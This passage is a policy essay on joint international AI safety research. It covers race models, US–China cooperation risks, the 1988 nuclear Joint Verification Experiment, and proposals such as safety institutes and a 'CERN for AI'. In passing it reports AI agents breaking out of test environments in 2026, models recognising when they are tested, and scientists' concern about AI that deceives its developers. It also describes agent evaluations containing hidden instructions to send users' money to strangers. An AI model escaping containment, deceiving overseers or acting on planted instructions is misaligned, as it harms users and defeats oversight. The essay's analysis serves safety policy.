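Joint safety research is politically easier to agree on than limits on AI development, because it doesn't require anyone to stop building anything. Governments could announce a joint programme and then use it as an argument against such limits.

Gan's figures suggest that safety research would be a poor substitute for limiting capability research. They cover the period in which AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Requiring every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power would lower the chance to 53.6 percent. A common limit on capability research, set in the laboratories' joint interest, would lengthen the period to 69 months and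 lower the chance to 4.1 percent.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. They also depend on the assumption that extra computing power adds little to safety research. Half of the progress is assumed to need no dedicated computing, and the other half to grow with the square root of the computing laboratories use for it, so five times the computing produces only about 1.6 times the progress. A joint programme that found better methods could do more than one that just bought more computing. The benefit of slowing down also depends on research in Gan's model, because slowing down helps mainly by giving safety knowledge time to accumulate.

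In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research could make restraint possible. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady pace. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and being ahead of safety carries a constant hazard of 0.3. If safety improves at half the maximum speed of development, the model's formulas rule out lasting restraint between evenly matched firms. At 80 percent of that speed, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At 90 percent, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

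An agreement would be most valuable in the middle case, because it could give each side a reason to expect restraint from the other. Safety research can't always remove the need for an agreement. If the hazard grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety, a race can persist even when safety improves almost as fast as AI does.

States could also share research in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a leader shares discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Cash might not work, because a leader that got far enough ahead would stop paying, and the laggard would foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its word. When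 the prize for winning is large, however, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The model covers technology in general, and safety results alone might not be valuable enough to secure much restraint.

In September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan thinks the audits can lower risk but doesn't expect them to slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. In calculations from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), some forms of restraint by the leading country alone reduced the danger from its own AI but raised the danger worldwide, because the follower kept racing.

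### What if companies ignore the results?

Research reduces risk only if developers use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several leading companies had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there was little evidence of how well these work over the long term. Some safety improvements also don't require a scientific breakthrough. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet and watching the test logs in real time would have helped it discover its models' break-ins sooner.

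The effect also depends on which developers use the results. If only the leader used the more efficient safety method in the race calculation, its safety would rise from 0.25 to about 0.67, higher than if both teams used it, because the method would in effect lengthen its lead. If only the second team used it, the leader's safety would fall to about 0.22, because its rival could overtake it at less risk to itself.

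These results seem to support keeping safety methods secret from rivals only because they assume that the winner alone can cause a disaster. The break-ins of 2026, however, involved models from more than one company. If a laggard's AI can cause a disaster too, the leader has a strong reason to want the laggard to use the best safety methods available.

Governments can make adoption more likely by choosing research into methods that save developers money or time, such as faster tests. Where that isn't enough, they can require developers to use a proven method as a condition of a licence, and a treaty could oblige every party to do the same. A cheap method is also easier to require, because companies have less reason to lobby against it or move elsewhere.

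### Which projects are worth sharing?

A joint project should reduce the danger if it reduces what developers must give up for safety by a larger factor than it narrows the lead, and if the leading developers use the results. It should also offer a large safety improvement, or one that applies to systems developers would build anyway, so that risk compensation doesn't cancel most of the benefit. Governments must not treat the project as a reason to forgo limits on development they would otherwise adopt.

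Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results on the most dangerous technologies until the improvement is large enough to reduce the overall risk. Researchers might also try to make a less powerful system safer, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one.

This advice is hard to follow in a joint programme. A state that held back results for safety reasons would look much like one that did so to gain an advantage, and the suspicion could increase the enmity the programme was supposed to reduce. The partners would do better to agree in advance which results to delay and who decides when to release them.

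## Which safety research could rival states do together?

American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, though Americans still do most of their safety research without foreign partners. The two governments have done far less together. Before funding joint work, a government has to consider what its rival could gain from it, which depends heavily on the topic.

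### Four risks, four kinds of research

In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers at Western universities and institutes, described four ways in which joint safety research could harm a state that takes part:

- *More dangerous AI everywhere.* The results could make the most capable models more capable still.
- *Help for the rival.* The rival could gain more than its partner, either from the results or from the knowledge and equipment that its partner provides.
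- *Exposed secrets.* The work could reveal sensitive facts about other technology. Researchers who study how AI might attack a power grid need to know the grid's weak points.
- *Openings for harm.* The rival could plant a backdoor, which is a hidden flaw that it can exploit later, or misuse shared resources.

They then looked for these risks in four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main risks | What limits the risks |
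|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Checking how much compute a training run used | Secrets about chips and data-centre security; backdoors | Researchers can restrict checks to facts that both sides already know |
| Shared protocols | Standards for reporting incidents | States or companies may push standards that favour themselves | The work writes down existing knowledge, and nobody needs access to an AI system |
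| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Either side could use it to build more powerful AI; backdoors | Each side can see much of what the other does on a shared system |
| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do | Secrets about weapons; techniques that improve models; access to a rival's models | Researchers can choose less sensitive subjects, such as bias |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly confirms existing claims. Working out which data a company used to train its model could reveal a great deal, but confirming that it used a particular dataset reveals much less. Joint development also gives each side a reason to trust the finished tool. The worst danger is a backdoor that lets a state appear to comply while it cheats. The researchers suggest reducing this risk by developing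 the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols carry little technical risk, but politics can distort them. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of their own. This has given China a justification for making foreign companies follow telecommunications standards that Chinese firms had promoted. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception.

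Evaluations are riskier partly because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A rival that learned a better technique of this kind could use it immediately. A precise test of a dangerous skill would also give a state that wanted the skill a score to aim for.

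This ranking compares risks but not benefits. Protocols rank well partly because they involve little new research, so a programme that chose only the safest topics might discover very little. The ranking also reflects what Western researchers think a rival could exploit. A Chinese group might worry more about inspectors and less about standards.

### An incident form and a weapons test

Developing a shared format for incident reports would be one of the safest joint projects. The two governments would agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, what a report should contain and who should receive it. None of this requires access to a model or makes one more capable. The reports could also cover incidents that companies keep private, which public databases of AI incidents miss because they rely on news articles.

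The format would be immediately useful for the proposed US–China incident channel. Officials proposed the channel for incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*), but technical staff could still draft a form while diplomats negotiate the rest.

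The completed forms would be more sensitive than the blank one. If a report identified the software flaw an AI agent had used to escape, others could learn how to repeat the escape. The governments could agree to describe the harm at once and withhold the technical details until someone had fixed the flaw.

Joint testing of models for weapons knowledge would raise all four concerns. Suppose American and Chinese experts tested whether each other's models could help a beginner make a biological weapon. To write realistic questions, they would need to know which steps usually defeat beginners, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. They would use the strongest methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and might need versions with the safeguards removed. The results would show which model was most useful for making such a weapon. Someone with privileged access to the models or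 testing systems could also copy or tamper with them.

Parts of this project are still worth sharing. The two countries could publish a common method for a controlled trial, including how to choose participants, what help the comparison group receives and how to report uncertainty. They could also agree on how large an effect should delay a model's release. Each country would then write its own secret questions and test its own models. Both would know what an honest test involves, though neither could be sure that the other had run one.

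### What scientists from both countries want

Two series of meetings show where Chinese and Western scientists already agree. One is the Singapore Conference on AI, whose April 2025 meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The document aimed to identify research that experts broadly agree is valuable. It reflected the views of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*. It divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

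An update followed in July 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also give priority to three problems that have become more pressing:

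- AI-assisted cyberattacks, sexual abuse images and other misuse.
- Downloadable models that are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and whose safeguards users can remove.
- Models that recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the test results less reliable.

The contributors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Others work for the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and a think tank under China's industry ministry. All took part as individuals. No contributor is listed as working for a US government agency, so the agreement between American and Chinese experts does not include the US government.

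Casper and Mindermann use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that competitors can share with little downside, and compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Their examples include risk thresholds and some verification methods. They call for faster public and private investment so that safety research keeps up with commercial progress. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so some of the money should go to getting developers to use those methods.

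The other series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, issues shorter statements, mainly to governments. At its first meeting in 2023, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that governments and companies must "invest heavily" in frontier safety research, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The Venice statement of 2024 set the target mentioned in the previous section, a third of AI research and development. Gardels reports that it also called on states, companies and philanthropists to support several independent funds, with much of the work going into verification methods that protect secrets.

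In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive their developers. They asked for limits that outsiders could verify and for research into systems that are safe by design. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists signatories including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, an Anthropic researcher, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, and two staff members of the think tank that also contributed to the Singapore update.

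The latest statement comes from London in April 2026. Yao, Bengio, Zhang and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell were among the signatories, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It concentrates on terrorists, criminals and other attackers outside governments. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that attackers with few resources will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It asks governments to fund:

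- sustained research on safeguards against biological misuse;
- long-term protection of digital infrastructure, for instance by replacing old systems and rewriting code in languages that prevent common errors;
- ways to detect, contain and respond to AI-assisted biological attacks.

Rival governments have a good reason to cooperate against cyberattacks and biological weapons when they face a common enemy, but joint research on these subjects would also expose the most secrets. The London statement addresses this by calling on each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models, while exchanging warnings about threats and software flaws. It also calls for legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing before a model's release and could delay the release.

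The two series are only partly independent. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang founded the dialogues and sit on the Singapore steering committee. The Singapore update cites Bucknall and colleagues for its idea of mutual interest, and Bucknall and Mindermann worked on both texts. Agreement between the series shows that an influential group of scientists can find common ground, but it is weak evidence of what security officials in either country would accept.

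### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on a narrower problem, developing tools to pace automated AI development. In such development, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI.

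*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for tools that would make a slowdown possible if it became necessary. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Such tools suit joint research because a government can help build a measuring tool without deciding whether to use it. Casper and Mindermann list a closely related priority, measuring how much AI research AI systems are doing and alerting outside authorities when the amount crosses a legal threshold.

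OpenAI endorsed the idea and hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. American leadership would make the work easier to start, but China is unlikely to trust a tool that American companies and officials designed without Chinese involvement. If the tools are meant to support an agreement between the two countries, Chinese engineers need to take part before the design is settled.

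### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem over nuclear tests. Their 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. During the 1980s, when the US Senate had not yet approved it, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Americans estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded abroad. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens these waves, while the cooler rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. In 1965, the formula based on Nevada had overestimated an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

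van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, write that American officials corrected for only about half of the difference that the data suggested. Data from explosions of known size would have helped, but the treaty provided for exchanging them only after ratification. Some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements.

President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Workers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes the cable. The speed at which it shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out measurement methods on one test in each country. On 17 August 1988 Reagan announced the Nevada test and said that scientists from both countries would be there to measure it (Reagan Library, 1988). Both sides also measured the Soviet test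 near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

The Nevada results were embarrassing for the United States. CORRTEX measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic stations far from the site measured 140, which the Soviet news agency said was the planned size. American officials replied that the explosion had been within the limit. They may well have been right, because CORRTEX had a claimed error of about 30 percent, but they had been less forgiving of uncertain readings from Soviet tests. After the second test, Reagan said that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

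The dispute was partly about how to interpret measurement error. American officials put the error of the seismic method at a factor of two, so that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some officials argued that the Soviet Union could test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply, but it could not control whether the error made a test look smaller or larger. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of producing a reading of 150 or below, and an equally small chance of a reading above 600.

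Several independent methods would also have reduced the error. If each has an error factor of *K*, then for *Z* methods:

combined error factor = e^(ln *K* / √*Z*)

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. In 1988 the research office of the US Congress concluded that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

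The experiment and the talks that followed led to detailed verification rules, and in September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, along with a related one on peaceful nuclear explosions. *Joint Verification Experiment*, an archived history of cooperation between American and Russian laboratories, credits the scientists with making ratification possible, but van der Vink and Paine think the long delay occurred more because Americans disagreed about whether to limit tests at all than because they had real doubts about verification.

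CORRTEX works only if engineers prepare the site before an announced explosion, so it could not detect secret tests under a complete ban. A former American defence official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this as an advantage, because time spent on irrelevant methods would hold off demands for a ban. A government could use joint AI research in the same way, to look cooperative while avoiding limits.

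### Would a similar experiment work for AI?

The experiment shows that rivals can admit each other's scientists to secret sites when they agree on exactly what the visitors will measure. It also created useful relationships. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said that meeting American nuclear physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures.

But the treaty required little of either side. Before the limit took effect in 1976, both countries had almost two years to test larger weapons, and the United States used the time to obtain the data it needed for its next generation of warheads. A limit on frontier AI would require the leading countries to give up much more. Each government also controlled its own weapons laboratories, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. A new competitor could also appear during talks on an AI limit.

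Speed is another problem. The first joint test took place eight months after the summit agreement, which would be quick enough for many AI projects, but Senate approval took another two years. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task AI can handle would double about nine times between the summit and the Senate vote, and a method for testing one model's behaviour might be useless by then.

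American and Chinese engineers could take their own instruments to a data centre in each country, run a training job of known size and compare their readings. This would show how much their readings differed before anyone used the instruments to accuse a government of cheating. The engineers would need to repeat the comparison when chip designs or number formats changed, but not for every new model.

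### Why governments might refuse

American opponents of joint research can point to the copying of American models. In September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Willison quotes an earlier call by Anthropic for a crackdown on such operations. According to Reuters, in talks in July Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Lim and Kok list the accusations among the obstacles to cooperation.

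The risk of distillation is a strong objection to giving Chinese testers access to unreleased American models, since they could collect answers that no customer can obtain. The objection is weak for a shared incident-reporting form, because distillation mostly uses products that companies already sell, and refusing to write a form with China would not stop it.

Even friendly testing between American companies is hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Governments that regard each other as military threats would find such tests even harder to arrange.

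Some in China suspect that safety talks are a form of containment. The United States restricts China's supply of advanced chips, and a shared limit on AI development could lock in the American lead. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks gave Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument for talks may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also give Chinese security officials a good reason to avoid them.

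China would have less cause for suspicion if it helped choose the topics and if every check applied equally to American data centres. But it would still have a disadvantage in chips, and a Chinese government that thought it could catch up only by racing might refuse to help build tools for enforcing a limit.

### Safeguards

Keeping topics narrow is the most useful protection. Universities already check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult export-control lists, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these procedures consider the particular technology. They offer as a model the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own aircraft. An AI agreement could likewise specify what an instrument may record, such as the amount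 of computing but not the model or its data.

If the partners publish all their results, neither gains an exclusive advantage, and outsiders can look for backdoors. Publication works well for incident forms and verification software, but it would be reckless for tests of weapons knowledge because it would help the attackers the London scientists fear. Such tests should stay in separate national programmes, even if that means less cooperation on the most urgent risks.

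A neutral host can keep scientists talking when relations between their governments are poor. Singapore has brought together employees of competing American and Chinese companies, who can speak without committing anyone else because they attend as individuals. A host can't stop visitors from misusing what they learn, so neutral hosting works best for meetings that don't involve secrets.

Each side can build its own instrument to a published design and compare readings, which reduces the need for trust because neither relies on a machine its rival might have altered. Bucknall and colleagues also note that some proposed devices would work without detailed knowledge of the chips they monitor, which would protect the chips' designs. But separate instruments can give different readings, as in Nevada, where the American readings were 11 to 16 percent higher than the Soviet one. The partners in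 an AI experiment should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept as ordinary error.

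## How could a joint public research programme be organised?

States that agree on which research to do together still have to decide who will do it, who will pay and who will control the results. They could set up any of four kinds of organisation:

- *An assessment panel* reviews what scientists already know and does no experiments.
- *A network of national institutes* lets government laboratories test models together, while each keeps its own staff and budget.
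- *A safety laboratory* employs its own researchers to study AI models but doesn't try to build the most capable ones.
- *A joint frontier project* does safety research and also builds frontier models.

Governments already run panels and a network. The laboratory and the frontier project are still mostly proposals. People call both a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

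### Scientific panels

At a summit in England in 2023, governments commissioned a review of the risks of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries have nominated advisers. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the staff. The report describes the evidence but does not recommend policies, which are left to governments.

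The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may come from the same country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They must write a yearly summary of the evidence on non-military AI.

Panels cost little, need almost no computing power and publish what they write. But they have no right to see a company's unreleased models, so they depend on what developers and researchers disclose. The governments behind a panel can end it by not renewing its mandate.

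Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warn that a panel with members from many countries may struggle to agree when so much about AI is uncertain. They add that it would have little to summarise, because research on the risks of advanced AI is scarce, whereas a recent climate assessment drew on 14,000 papers. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, still considers a panel more feasible than a joint laboratory, because it needs fewer resources and suits a field whose researchers are spread around the world. But if nobody knows how to measure a danger, a panel can only report that the research is missing, and somebody else has to do the experiments.

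### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the government had yet to settle many questions about what the institute could do.

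The network has published three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was mainly a trial run for comparing methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts.

The second test examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers English and nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes tested two downloadable models with more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and the AI systems grading the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. A model that passes its safety tests in English may therefore be less safe in other languages.

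The third test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and leaks, which the institutes translated from English into eight languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a list of posts to publish in which one post included a password. An agent that refused an innocent task failed that task, so it couldn't score well by refusing everything.

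The institutes gave the agents simulated tools, which made the test less realistic but prevented mistakes from harming anyone outside it. That was sensible, given that agents broke out of more realistic tests in 2026. The participants cared less about the scores than about learning how to test agents. They found few public tests designed for agents, so they had to adapt questions written for chatbots. They also had to agree on which parts of the tools' code to translate. In the cybersecurity work, they examined how bugs in the test machines and the wording of prompts affected the results.

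These lessons have led to shared advice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists practices the members agree on, such as stating a test's purpose beforehand, describing methods well enough for others to repeat them, and reporting uncertainty. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members also work in pairs. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether agents could finish ordinary office tasks without leaking data.

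### Who controls a joint test?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the ten members did in the three joint tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models. In the agent test, Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, translated material into Kiswahili and helped to analyse the results, but there is no record that it ran a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

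Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator must be free to choose its methods and publish its findings, and must be able to run and repeat the tests and continue over time. A state that only translates questions has to trust whoever runs the model. That may be acceptable when friendly governments test chatbots, but not when the result could trigger a penalty. If rivals ever join such a network, each should be able to rerun any test on its own computers.

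The network also has no power over companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the UK's institute, one of the best resourced, cannot compel a developer to share a model and relies on goodwill. Each government pays for its own institute and can withdraw from a test at any time. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third tests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every member presumably does the same, which limits the network to work that its members consider in their interests.

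### A laboratory for safety research only

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project with its own engineers and substantial computing power. It would recruit leading researchers to study how to make AI reliable and harder to misuse. They expect governments such as those of the US and the UK to start it with AI companies and civil society groups. It would later open to many countries. The project would publish its safety findings. Members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give other states a reason to join.

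The Safety Project would not build frontier models, so it would need access to companies' models. Developers would be reluctant to grant it because researchers might copy a model or learn how to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues suggest that the type of access should depend on the research. Researchers can design many tests by sending a model questions and reading its answers. They need the model itself to study its inner workings, but an older one is often enough. Downloadable models are recent enough for much of this work, so the project wouldn't always need a company's permission. It would still need the newest models to study dangers that appear only in them.

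The laboratory could also draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work has the most effect. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts in both places. This would keep the laboratory up to date with the latest models, but its staff would also depend on the companies they were studying. Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that large technology companies could dominate such a laboratory because they have more money and expertise.

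A governing board could formally stop the laboratory's work, but a company could also stop much of it by ending access. Member states could prevent this by requiring developers to provide access as a condition of their licences.

### Plans to build frontier models together

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, has proposed a European institution that would develop its own frontier models. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. A more detailed follow-up plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), allocates about €25 billion to data centres. That leaves €1.7–3.3 billion a year for everything else, a rough indication of how much cheaper a laboratory could be if it didn't train frontier models.

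The founding members would be countries of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, together with the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Each would send a political representative to a board, where votes would depend partly on how much a country had paid. Major decisions would need a large majority. If votes depended entirely on payments and a decision needed two thirds of the votes, a country that had paid more than a third of the total could block it. An executive director would run the institution from day to day.

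The institution would publish its models openly while they were fairly safe. If they became too dangerous to publish, it would license them to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell only access to them.

The plan is partly about safety, and Juijn and colleagues call reliable AI an unsolved scientific problem. But they also want Europe to catch up with the United States and China, and Petropoulos and colleagues say the institution must strengthen the EU's economy and security to justify its existence. These aims could conflict, because a safety test that delayed a model by six months would also slow Europe's effort to catch up. The budget may also be too small for Europe to catch up, given that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. A European project that hurried to reach the frontier would add another competitor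 to the race.

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, has outlined a plan in which safety comes before speed. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and work through four steps:

1. Build chips and data centres that are very hard to steal from or tamper with.
2. Pool safety research, let companies test each other's models and agree on how much risk is acceptable.
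3. Combine computing power and expertise to build AI far more capable than people.
4. Spread the benefits around the world, partly through weaker versions of the most capable AI.

The order of the steps matters because thieves would be tempted to steal pooled knowledge about building powerful AI. A coalition far ahead of everyone else could also slow down for safety without being overtaken, which close competitors can't do. Brundage describes the third step as the most dangerous and admits not knowing how to handle military uses. A member with its own secret project might vote for delays to catch up, so Brundage suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random.

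The most centralised plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all others. Inspectors would then have only one legal developer to watch. But the plan leaves open how to persuade governments to accept such a ban, and a mistake or a takeover inside the only developer would affect everyone. Its main purpose is safety, as with Brundage's coalition and the Safety Project.

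| | Assessment panel | Network of institutes | Safety laboratory | Joint frontier project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts whom governments choose | Ten governments' institutes | States, possibly with companies and universities | European states and close partners (Petropoulos and colleagues); companies and countries (Brundage); signatory states (MAGIC) |
| Money | Little | Each member pays for its own institute | Shared, with no published estimate | €30–35 billion over three years in the European plan |
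| Computing power | Almost none | Each institute's own | Large | As much as leading companies have |
| Access to company models | Published information only | Voluntary, or through downloadable models | By agreement with developers | Builds its own; Brundage's coalition would also include developers |
| Ownership of results | Public | Mostly public | Safety results public; others licensed to members | Open, licensed or secret, depending on the danger |
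| Who can stop the work | The governments behind it | Each member, for its own part | The board, or a company that ends access | The member states' representatives; Brundage leaves the voting rules open |

### How well does the CERN comparison hold?

CERN's founders agreed in the 1950s to do "pure scientific and fundamental" research, to avoid military work and to make their results public. They could promise this because a discovery about subatomic particles gave no country an obvious weapon or product. Frazier doubts that states would make the same promise about AI, which many of them want for their armed forces and their economies. If a joint laboratory discovered a much cheaper way to train AI, every member would want to use it, but few would want to make it public.

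CERN developed the World Wide Web for physicists and gave the software away in 1993. The web turned out to have enormous commercial value, but few people foresaw this at the time, whereas governments already expect AI to be valuable.

No company owns a rival to CERN's largest particle accelerator, so countries that want to do experiments that require it have to cooperate. In AI, private companies already own the best equipment and employ many of the best researchers. A public laboratory would have to persuade them to help or spend heavily to compete. It could grow faster than CERN did, because a data centre can start small and add chips, as Chatham House notes. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on CERN's accelerator over a decade.

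Some of CERN's rules would still be useful. Members pay according to their national income, and Frazier reports that they don't insist on getting their money back in contracts. Chatham House describes a council in which each state has one vote, which limits the influence of the largest payers. These rules would suit a safety laboratory, whose main results would be public anyway, but would be much harder to apply to a joint frontier project, because a government that had paid billions would want a say in who could use the models.

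### Would an inspection agency be more useful?

Some supporters of an AI treaty consider a joint laboratory a distraction. They think governments lack the will to set and enforce limits more than they lack research. They would start with a treaty that bans the most dangerous activities, then create an agency to check compliance, much as the IAEA does for nuclear sites. The recent break-ins support this view, because another laboratory would not have made developers take the simple precautions they had missed. A laboratory that built frontier models would also be one more developer for an agency to inspect.

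Frazier, by contrast, would put research before regulation. For decades, he writes, governments made rules for cars in response to accidents, often knowing little about what caused them. Crash tests later gave regulators better evidence, and stricter rules followed. AI inspectors need something similar, since they still can't prove what a foreign data centre has computed.

The IAEA depends on research. It runs a laboratory near Vienna that analyses samples from nuclear sites, and several of its members pay to develop new inspection techniques. In 1992, sample analysis contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. An agency that had the right to visit sites but could not analyse samples would have missed the discrepancy.

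Inspectors' need for research doesn't justify building frontier models, because a fairly small safety laboratory could develop ways to check chips and test models for an inspection agency to use. Governments also shouldn't wait for the research to finish before starting inspections. Car makers sold dangerous cars for decades before good crash tests existed, and even crude rules helped drivers in the meantime. If governments can afford only one new institution, an agency with the power to enter data centres seems more urgent than a large laboratory, because governments can pay for research later, but they can't get that access without consent.

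### What could members withhold from a violator?

A research programme could also encourage states to keep their promises. Ho and colleagues suggest giving states access to advanced AI if they accept strict rules. Under the European plan, a member that misbehaved could lose its vote, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership.

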